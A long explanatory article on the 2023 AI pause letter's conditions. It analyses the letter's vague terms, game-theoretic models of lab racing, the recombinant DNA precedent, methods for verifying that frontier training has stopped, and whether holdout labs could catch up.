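# The 2023 AI pause letter's conditions: public, verifiable and including all key actors

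## What did the letter ask for, and why did it set conditions?

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories called on all artificial intelligence (AI) labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released a week earlier, for at least six months. They asked that the pause be public and verifiable and include all "key actors", and that governments impose one if the labs could not arrange it quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, but the labs did not pause.

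The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, drafted the letter. Its staff consulted the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups, according to FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March. Everyone else first saw the letter when FLI asked them to sign it. Someone broke the embargo by sharing the text on social media, and false names appeared on the list of signatories. By the night of Tuesday 28 March, more than 1,100 people had signed, according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). That May, FLI's list of prominent signatories included Elon Musk, the chief executive of Stability AI and three research scientists at DeepMind, but not the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic.

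A training run is the computation that produces a model, and pretraining is its first and usually largest stage. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations the run uses. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability of its time, as GPT-4 was in the spring of 2023. FLI wanted to stop only the runs that would go beyond that level. Smaller research projects could continue, and people could keep using and improving existing systems.

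### What the conditions left open

FLI set the labs this condition: "This pause should be public and verifiable, and include all key actors." FLI did not define almost any of these terms or specify exactly what should be paused, though both need defining. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that the letter does not define a model's "power". FLI replied in the FAQ that training compute could be used as a proxy, with a pause on runs above some threshold.

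A public pause could mean as little as a press release from each lab, or it could mean that each lab publishes which training runs it has stopped, which it is continuing and how large they are. Labs treat much of that information as a trade secret. In its FAQ, FLI wrote only of a public commitment, so it probably meant the weaker version.

The harder condition is that the pause be verifiable, which means that checks give each party grounds for believing, beyond the others' word, that they are keeping the agreement. FLI named no inspector, no records to inspect and no standard of proof. Kahn and WIRED's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* both pointed this out at once. The WIRED article also contains an unintended example of the problem. It quotes a draft of the letter that referred to "the currently-being-trained GPT-5", a phrase that does not appear in the final letter.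 OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company was not training GPT-5, but the public had only OpenAI's word for this.

The letter does provide for outside auditors, but they would oversee the safety protocols that labs were to write during the pause rather than verify the pause itself. It also asks policymakers to build several things, including tracking of "large pools of computational capability", that would give a verifier much of what they would want. But FLI conceded in the FAQ that this wider programme would take longer than six months, so it did not expect these tools to exist during the pause, which had to be verifiable from its first day.

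FLI asked "all AI labs" to pause, set the condition that the pause include "all key actors", and referred in the FAQ to "a very small pool of actors who possess this capability". The last description fits the purpose best, and it would make the key actors the developers able to train a system above the pause's limit. It still leaves unclear whether a government programme would count, or a company that could reach the limit within four months. FLI also did not give anyone the task of listing the key actors.

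The fallback is even less specific. Governments should "step in and institute a moratorium", meaning a pause with the force of law, if the labs did not pause "quickly". The letter set no deadline. Since the labs were to stop immediately, a few weeks' delay might already count as failure, but FLI did not say who would decide that, which governments should act, or what they should do to a company that disobeyed. Kahn reported that Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who opposed the letter, argued that there was no realistic way to carry out the pause without government enforcement. If he was right, the whole proposal depended on government action, which WIRED's reporter thought unlikely within six months.

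An open letter need not be as precise as a treaty, and some vagueness helps it collect signatures. The letter's gaps still matter because FLI's own case for the pause depends on the conditions.

### The argument from competitive pressure

The Future of Life Institute cited competition to explain why no lab worried about its next model had declined to train it. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had all acknowledged the risks in public, and the institute wrote that it believed the labs "themselves would like a pause, but might feel competitive pressure" to keep going. A public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. On this account, the conditions make a pause bearable for each lab. If the commitment is public and verifiable, a lab knows that its rivals have promised to stop and can check that they are keeping the promise. Including every key actor prevents a rival outside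 the agreement from overtaking the labs that pause.

FLI's best evidence that a leading lab might accept such a deal was *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI had written that "at some point" the leading developers might need to agree to limit how fast the compute behind new models grows. FLI quoted the passage and added, "We agree. That point is now." But FLI wanted a stop, while OpenAI had in mind slower growth and gave no date. Still, OpenAI had accepted in writing that restraint would have to be joint and at least partly visible from outside. It described the limit as an agreement among the leading developers, and in the same paragraph it wrote that major governments should have insight into training runs above a certain scale.

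The evidence for competitive pressure is better now than it was in 2023. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition acknowledging that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one lab from slowing down alone. Employees do not speak for their companies, and people at competing labs have some reason to blame their competitors. But the petition matches what FLI could only say it believed three years earlier.

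### A two-lab game

Axios called the labs' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma". If that is right, a public and verifiable promise is not enough. A simple game illustrates why. Two labs each choose whether to pause or race, and the table gives the payoffs to one of them. The payoffs are invented, and FLI published no such game.

| | Other lab pauses | Other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| This lab pauses | 3 | 0 |
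| This lab races | 2 or 4 | 1 |

Everything turns on the bottom-left cell, the reward for racing while the other lab stands still.

Suppose a lab's payoff is 3 if both labs pause, 2 if it races while its rival pauses, 1 if both race, and 0 if it pauses alone. If the lab thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Pausing is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/2. Game theorists call this an assurance game: both labs prefer a joint pause to any other outcome, and each races only if it fears the other will. Publicity and verification can be enough here, without any punishment, because they only need to raise *p* above 1/2.

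Now suppose racing alone is worth 4. The expected value of racing is then 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is exactly 1 more than that of pausing, whatever *p* is. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Even a lab that is certain its rival has stopped does better by racing, so learning more about the rival does not help. A penalty can make racing less attractive. If a lab that races has a chance *q* of being detected and then faces a penalty *F*, pausing is the better choice when *q* × *F* is greater than 1. The penalty must exceed 2 if the chance of detection is one in two, and 10 if it is one in ten. Governments can impose such penalties far more easily than competitors can, so a government moratorium could supply them. Verification still matters in this version because it detects labs that break the pause, though reassuring the other labs is no longer enough to keep them from racing.

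FLI's FAQ assumes the game with the 2. A lab that would like a pause and keeps going only because of its rivals prefers joint restraint to racing ahead alone. FLI also insisted in the FAQ that nobody "wins" by launching potentially uncontrollable systems. The call for a moratorium makes most sense in the game with the 4, where a lab would rather race ahead alone. Together the two conditions cover both games, although FLI argued only for the first.

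How confident a lab must be that its rival will pause depends on *t*, the reward from racing alone. If *t* is below 3, the lab should pause when *p*, its confidence that the rival will pause, exceeds 1/(4 − *t*). That threshold is one half when *t* is 2, two thirds when it is 2.5 and about 91 percent when it is 2.9. If *t* is 3 or more, no level of confidence is enough. Extra rivals also make pausing harder to justify. Suppose one racing rival is enough to spoil the pause, and a lab thinks each of three rivals has an independent 80 percent chance of stopping. The chance that all three stop is then 51 percent, which is just sufficient when *t* is 2. A fourth rival lowers it to 41 percent, so the lab races.

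Nobody has measured the value of *t* that real labs face, and the theoretical work points both ways. In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three racing labs get through a "takeoff period" in 18 months, whereas under a common rule it would take 69. Impatience and the shared risk of disaster explain only part of that speed, and the contest for a prize explains the rest, which suggests a high *t*. But the calibration sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs put half their compute into research, which means the 18 months partly reflects an assumption about how hard labs race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the contrary case that racers may overestimate the prize and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race too.

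In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), whether firms race or pace themselves depends on the level of risk. Two profit-maximising firms choose how fast to develop at every moment, while safety advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern in which neither firm would gain by changing its behaviour alone. At middling risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria, much as in the game with the 2. At high risk, only pacing is an equilibrium, a possibility that the table above does not include.

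In their model, firms that start level with safety do better pacing together than racing together when the effective hazard of disaster exceeds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), where *α* − *β* is the rate at which profits grow if both race side by side, and *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of racing speed. If racing would raise profits by 20 percent a year and safety moves at half racing speed, the cut-off is a hazard of roughly 10 percent a year. It seems to follow that labs with different views of the risk may disagree about whether pacing together is better than racing. A lab that puts the hazard at 1 percent a year has little reason to want the pause that its more worried rival wants.

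Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The same holds in the small game if the labs play it repeatedly. With *t* at 4, a lab that cheats gains 1 a month while its rival is pausing and loses 2 a month once the rival notices and races too. In a six-month pause, a lab that cheats from the start ends up 3 worse off than if it had kept its word if it goes unnoticed for three months, but 3 better off if it goes unnoticed for five. Fast detection can therefore partly replace a fine, except at the very end, when a lab that cheats only in the last month faces no retaliation before the pause runs out.

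### The recombinant DNA precedent

FLI cited recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing together genes from different organisms, as a precedent for the pause. In the early 1970s some biologists worried that the technique might create new pathogens, such as gut bacteria that cause cancer. In July 1974 a committee under the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in leading journals. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025), the committee asked scientists throughout the world to voluntarily defer two types of experiment. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other put DNA from animal viruses into carriers that could infect bacteria. For experiments that joined other animal DNA to such carriers, the committee asked only for careful thought. The pause lasted about seven months, until an international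 conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Histories usually call it a moratorium, although no government ordered it.

The pause was public and seems to have been universal. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study written with AI risk in mind, concludes that everyone heeded it despite disagreements, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it "universally observed". But it was not verifiable enough to satisfy a suspicious rival. Grace notes that nobody enforced it, and "universally observed" probably means that no breach came to light. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025), the Soviet Union had by then begun a programme called FERMENT to make weapons with recombinant DNA. This is not evidence that Soviet scientists did the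 deferred experiments during those months, but Berg's committee had no way to find out whether they did.

The precedent is therefore a pause that relied on trust, and that trust was imperfect. Charles Weissmann, a Swiss molecular biologist, recalled in 1975 that some Europeans had suspected the Americans of setting up "a closed shop", in which they would go on exploring their early results while a moratorium kept others out. This was a milder form of the competitive pressure that FLI described. It presumably helped that Berg brought the Cambridge biologist Sydney Brenner onto the organising committee and that European governments paid part of the cost of sending delegates.

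Trust also came more easily in 1974 than it would among AI labs, because the people who asked for the pause were largely the people who would have to observe it. Berg had already dropped a worrying experiment of his own, and Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who were central to developing the technique, helped prepare the letter. No frontier lab wrote FLI's letter. Berg's request was also narrow, so most molecular biology could continue. Grace reports that it was narrow partly to improve the chance that others would accept it. A company whose business is selling the most capable model cannot easily defer its next large training run.

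Money made a difference too. Grace records that Martin Rees, the British astronomer, suspects a voluntary consensus would be harder to reach today because the field in 1974 was small and commercial pressure was weaker. Stanford did file for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the pause, but this commercial interest was small compared with the $10 billion that Microsoft had put into OpenAI by the time of FLI's letter. In terms of the game, anyone who raced alone in 1974 had little to gain.

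The biologists' pause held without grant conditions to enforce it. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for most of the research, made safety guidelines a condition of its grants only after the Asilomar conference. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that companies without such grants followed the guidelines voluntarily. This supports FLI's case, because it shows commercial firms accepting restraint without legal compulsion. But the guidelines let the firms keep working under containment, which is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping. The biologists also had a definite event at which to decide whether to resume. FLI set a minimum length for its pause and asked for protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but didn't say who would judge whether they had.

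The letter's other precedents are weaker. In a footnote, FLI listed human cloning, human germline modification (heritable changes to human DNA), gain-of-function research (experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous) and eugenics, but gave no dates and didn't explain how anyone checked compliance. The germline case partly repeats Asilomar. *Trust in Science* traces the calls for a ban on germline editing to the Asilomar model, and some of the same scientists took part in both. Eugenics hardly fits, because opinion changed over two decades and no group of competitors agreed to stop at the same time. Cobb describes eminent biologists putting forward eugenic schemes at a London meeting in 1962, ideas that had become unacceptable in most countries by the 1980s. Cases that do fit are rare. *On Asilomars*, a lightly researched survey from Stanford Law School, counts "at least two" occasions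 on which scientists called for a halt to research until a meeting could sort out the issues.

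## Could outsiders check that training had stopped?

The gene-splicing experiments that biologists deferred in 1974 would have been hard for outsiders to detect. A large training run is easier to detect because it uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. But an inspector would still need to know which runs the pause forbids, where the chips are and what they are being used for.

### What to measure

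A lab could not use the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" to decide which training runs to cancel, because nobody can know before training whether a model will meet that description. The Future of Life Institute's suggested compute threshold is much easier to follow, since a lab knows roughly how much compute a run will take. FLI's *Policymaking in the Pause*, published in April 2023, recommended that governments require outside audits of some AI systems and regulate access to large amounts of computing power.

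The European Union has since put a compute threshold into law. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP). The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce the risks. The act does not forbid training above the threshold, and the Commission learns of it mainly from the developer.

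OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but the research group Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. In a well-run training job, one Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days. A run of GPT-4's size would therefore need about 5,800 of these chips for 100 days. They would cost more than $100 million and draw roughly 8 megawatts, including cooling and networking. Suppliers, utilities and dozens of engineers would all know something about them.

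That was a large project in 2023 but is a small one now. A site with 100,000 such chips, the number xAI installed in Memphis in 2024, could finish the same run in under six days. A separate site of 5,800 chips would also be hard to find from outside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that searching for secret data centres might work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. Satellites can spot construction, but they are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from the tens of thousands of other data centres.

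### Methods for checking chips

Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips themselves. Inspectors would locate them, exclude those that could not support a large training run, and check that the rest are running permitted workloads. The table lists the main methods, with the researchers' 2024 estimates of how long each would take to develop.

| Method | What inspectors observe | What it can establish | Readiness | Intrusiveness |
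|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and site visits | Chip identifiers and counts, with cameras to catch removals | Where declared chips are, but not what they do | Under 1 year | Entry to data centres, no code |
| Location checks by network | How fast a chip answers servers in known places | A chip's rough location | 2–4 years | No visits needed |
| Shutdown | A site's power supply | That the chips are idle | Under 1 year | Little access, but it stops permitted work too |
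| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | Networking equipment | That the groups cannot efficiently share one large run | Under 1 year | Visits and cameras, no code |
| Comparison with a known pattern | Power draw and network traffic | That chips are probably still doing approved work | Under 2 years | Temporary access to code |
| Partial re-running | Samples of a declared job, repeated in a data centre both sides trust | That the declared job took place | 1–5 years | Code, data and model weights enter the trusted site |
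| Secure processors sealed in with the chips | Operations or memory contents | Whether the chips obey agreed rules | 2–5 years | New hardware at every monitored chip |

Switching the chips off was the only method in the table that was ready on 22 March 2023. A registry needs people to compile it, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of the millions of existing AI chips. New chips are easier to track, since fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. The limit on data flow looks like the best option for a pause at short notice, because it lets companies keep serving customers with existing models. But it may hinder permitted work that moves a lot of data, such as video, and better methods of training across separate sites could make it useless.

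Verification technology is immature, but an inspector allowed to read the code running on a company's chips can tell whether it is a large training run without any new hardware. Companies and governments guard that code closely, so this check, though the quickest, is among the hardest for them to accept. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification is probably feasible even at short notice, but only with great political will and some cooperation from those being monitored.

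They had in mind a government prepared to spend billions of dollars to cheat in secret. The labs FLI addressed were companies. Their employees could resign and talk, and courts could order the companies to produce records. A check that would not convince the US government that China had stopped training might well convince Anthropic that OpenAI had. In either case, inspectors would have to detect cheating quickly. In the repeated game described earlier, a lab gains by cheating if it goes unnoticed for more than four months out of six, and the training run in the example takes a little over three. An inspector who discovered the run only when the finished model appeared would have very little time left before that point.

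At a site inspectors know about, the operator shows them what its chips have been doing, and they check whether the unexplained time is enough for a forbidden training run. A company with 100,000 chips has about 438 million chip-hours over six months, and a run of GPT-4's size needs about 14 million, or 3.2 percent. Inspectors must therefore account for nearly 97 percent of the company's computing to rule one out.

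*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how such accounts could work. Each company would log every job with its chip-hours, the person who started it and the code or model involved. It would sort the jobs by whether they improve AI capabilities and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. Dean and Larsen think this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to game the accounts.

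If that means 6 percent of all computing, the error would leave room for almost two runs of GPT-4's size at the company in the example. Their proposal can tolerate this error because it aims to move a much larger share of compute away from capabilities research, which falls from 66 to 20 percent of the total in their illustration. A single run of 10^26 FLOP would stand out, since it would take 16 percent of the company's chip-hours. Accounting this accurate could therefore enforce a limit near today's frontier, but probably not FLI's original limit at a company this size.

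### What a compute limit misses

Even a perfectly enforced limit would let capabilities rise, because algorithmic efficiency, the capability achieved with a given amount of training compute, keeps improving. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put models and tests on a common scale and estimated that efficiency grows about sixfold a year. Earlier estimates were lower, and Scher and Thiergart had used about threefold. Over six months, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 2.4 at the sixfold rate and about 1.7 at the threefold rate.

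So a lab that respected a limit of 2 × 10^25 FLOP throughout FLI's pause could end it with a model that would have needed almost 5 × 10^25 at the start. Holding capability steady would require halving the limit about every four and a half months, or every seven and a half months at the slower rate. The gain in capability is tolerable in a six-month pause. Over two years, however, the number of chips in the example would fall from 5,800 to about 640 at the slower rate and 160 at the faster one, and inspectors would have to watch far more sites.

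Anthropic's figures suggest that the problem is already serious. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A pause with its limit at 10^26 FLOP would have allowed them. They used at most five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4 but are vastly more capable. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. Outsiders would therefore need its records to enforce a threshold.

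The alternative is to limit something closer to capability. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text at the end of pretraining. Labs would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects better methods as well as more chips, so limiting it would cover much of the progress from efficiency that a limit on chips would miss. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, and Kaplan lists this independence among its basic features. A lab could therefore keep improving its models without changing their pretraining loss. An outsider would also need access to the raw model to confirm the loss.

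### Checking research

If better methods can undo a limit on chips, a long pause may have to restrict research into those methods. FLI did not ask for such restrictions. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could verify them, using a draft treaty from 2025 as the framework, but leaves open which research to ban.

The main difficulty is detecting small-scale research. Scher cites an analysis which found that developers had produced around half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100 chips' worth of computing, or about 10^21 FLOP. Eight of the chips in the earlier example could do that much computing in under four days. This is one twenty-thousandth of the computing in a GPT-4 run, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

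Checking would be difficult, but two facts make it easier. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need enough chips to be detected. This suggests that efficiency would grow more slowly during a pause than the sixfold figure implies, although nobody knows by how much. Few people also have the necessary skills. Scher's rough estimate is tens of thousands. This scarcity will matter less as AI systems take over more of the research, because anyone with a copy of a capable model could then use it to do the work.

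Scher lists 28 candidate mechanisms, and most concern people and documents more than chips. Governments could protect whistleblowers and pay them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does with 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. Employees from different parts of a company could sign statements that no banned research is under way. An AI system could read a lab's code and report to inspectors only whether the code breaks the rules. Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that the declared research does not explain.

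These mechanisms vary in strength. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but none has ever done so. Polygraphs are also on the list, although scientists have not established that they work for screening. Scher guesses that a credible ban would cut frontier research to 1 to 10 percent of its former level, mostly because people and investors obey the law, but calls the figure speculative. If it is roughly right, most of the reduction would come from deterrence, and inspection would mainly keep the threat of enforcement believable.

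Any such rule also needs to define what it covers. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss useful capabilities research. They note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. This would be easy to check, but it would also restrict the safety research that a pause is supposed to make time for.

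### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone working inside a lab can judge what a computing job is for, which is hard to tell from a chip count. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that every frontier company give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished products. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down and put it first in a wider plan.

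Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Scher similarly cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Both kinds of inspector have legal authority, and a bank cannot make its supervisor leave. But an AI company that voluntarily invites evaluators decides what they may see and can end the arrangement.

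In October, Anthropic began giving such access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people, with company equipment and workspace. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's part is a six-week on-site pilot reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

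OpenAI's version is narrower than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not already approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. These restrictions matter a lot for checking a pause, because an evaluator needs to meet engineers who know about a hidden run without the company arranging it.

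METR's work at Anthropic gives a better idea of what access can achieve. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration, with some uncertainty, to AI systems doing AI research. METR could not have learned this by inspecting chips. It also read a private version of Anthropic's risk report, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

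Embedded evaluators could also detect a forbidden run sooner. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for dangers that arise while a company is still developing it or using it internally. During a pause, a test before release might reveal a forbidden run only after it had ended, whereas an evaluator inside the company could learn of it in the first week. So far, though, the evaluators' job is to assess risk. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, so Anthropic has not asked METR to confirm that any run has stopped.

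### Public promises and confidential checks

FLI asked for a pause that was both public and verifiable, and the events of 2026 show how easily a company can provide one without the other. In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models. This gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, as Pachocki acknowledged in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The disclosure was public and went against OpenAI's competitive interests, but readers cannot check the loss curve themselves.

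METR saw the evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it reported that Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and state where they depended on redacted material. American bank supervision works in much the same way, because examiners see a bank's books but the law keeps most of their findings confidential.

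Checking a pause would require less secrecy than a risk assessment. The evaluator would report only whether a company had started any training run above an agreed limit, which would reveal little beyond what the company had already promised in public. The evaluator could publish that answer and keep the logs private. Competitors would have to trust the evaluator's competence and independence, and believe that it had seen all the computing the company used, including any rented elsewhere. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither METR nor anyone else yet has enough access at OpenAI to give that answer.

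## Who would have to take part, and what if one refused?

METR can report on Anthropic because Anthropic gave it access. A developer that stays outside the pause shares its logs with nobody and has made no promise that anyone could check. The value of everyone else's promises therefore depends on who the key actors are and how far such a developer could advance while the others pause.

### A list that goes out of date

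In March 2023 the pool of key actors was very small, as FLI said. OpenAI had just released GPT-4. Google, which owned DeepMind, had the chips and the people to train a larger model, and Anthropic was working towards one. No Chinese company had a model that came close to GPT-4.

Elon Musk, the letter's best-known signatory, incorporated X.AI Corp. (xAI) on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the letter, according to Nevada company records. He announced the company that July. Its first model, Grok, came out in November and was weaker than GPT-4. Grok-2, which roughly matched GPT-4, followed in August 2024, 17 months after the incorporation. Musk did not break the letter's terms, because xAI could not have trained anything above the limit during the six months. But a two-year pause with a fixed list of members would not have covered his company. Musk has indicated that he takes part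 in the race because it would happen without him, according to the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

Other newcomers included Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models and started in the same month as the letter, and DeepSeek, which started that July. A pause of more than about a year would need a rule that automatically makes anyone who acquires enough chips a key actor.

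The number of key actors today depends on where the limit is set, and at the very top there are three. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?") (祁, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold all of the first ten places in a ranking by the firm Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is twelfth, with 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Part of that gap dates from October, when the firm added harder engineering and science tasks and more questions that developers cannot see in advance. Before that revision, the same Kimi model ranked fourth.

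A lower limit would cover many more companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. Some of the Chinese companies might still stay under a limit on training compute. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was more capable than GPT-4 but took only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

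Many Chinese developers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and train further. Nobody can recall these models once they are released. Scher and colleagues address this with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. About 30 H100 chips would reach that limit in 100 days, so a pause that covered open-weight models would have thousands of potential key actors.

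### Could a holdout catch up?

The Future of Life Institute argued in its FAQ that a six-month pause would be too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody "wins" such a race anyway.

A holdout that believed the second answer would have no reason to race. But one that expects to control its systems will race anyway, and if FLI is right about the danger, the labs that paused will suffer the consequences too. The second answer therefore supports a pause that includes everyone.

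Simple arithmetic can test the first answer:

remaining lead = initial lead − (length of pause × holdout's relative speed)

A relative speed of 1 means the holdout advances as fast as the leader did before stopping. For the initial lead, Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He was explaining why a six-week delay to Anthropic's own training was a real sacrifice.

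American rivals probably move at about the same speed. Chinese labs may be slower because they have fewer chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, suggests that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. The Chinese lab's relative speed would then be about 0.53. In the table, "a few months" means three, and a negative number means the holdout has overtaken.

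| Holdout | Lead at start (months) | After 6 months, speed 1 | After 6 months, speed 0.53 | After 12 months, speed 1 | After 12 months, speed 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American lab | 3 | −3 | – | −9 | – |
| Chinese lab, smaller gap | 6 | 0 | 2.8 | −6 | −0.3 |
| Chinese lab, larger gap | 12 | 6 | 8.8 | 0 | 5.7 |

FLI's answer was probably right in 2023, but now it mostly holds for a Chinese holdout and fails for an American one. Google announced Gemini Ultra, the first rival model it said could beat GPT-4, almost nine months after GPT-4's release. If both companies had worked at the same speed, OpenAI would have come out of a six-month pause about three months ahead. The table also slightly overstates the current leads, because "rarely more than" makes Amodei's figures closer to upper limits than averages.

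The relative speed is the least reliable number here because it may change once the leader stops. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese labs achieve with their own compute, talent and data from what they get from the United States. The latter includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). If American labs stopped producing better models, Chinese labs would have nothing new to distil from them.

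Nobody knows how large that part is. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports analysts' view that this is not the only explanation for their progress. 祁 attributes much of it to better algorithms and more efficient training. Theft could make the whole calculation irrelevant, because Parrack warns that a rival who stole a leading model's weights could close much of the American lead overnight.

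### Why a follower slows down

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the Texas A&M University economist Gan, presents an economic model that takes this into account. The model assumes that a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. In the simplest version, the follower's research closes a fixed amount *a* of the capability gap each month, while diffusion closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap. If the leader stops when the gap is *G*, the follower catches up after (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

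The follower slows down as it runs out of things to copy. If a follower that was six months behind initially advances four times as fast through diffusion as through its own research, it needs about twelve months to catch up. It would need only six if it relied entirely on its own research at a constant speed.

In the full model, research also speeds up as compute grows and as AI systems help with the work. Gan sets the numbers so that a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up, which implies that diffusion supplies 81 percent of its progress at the start. Both targets are judgments taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the 81 percent also rests on judgment rather than measurement. A follower with no diffusion but as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is shorter than the pause FLI called for.

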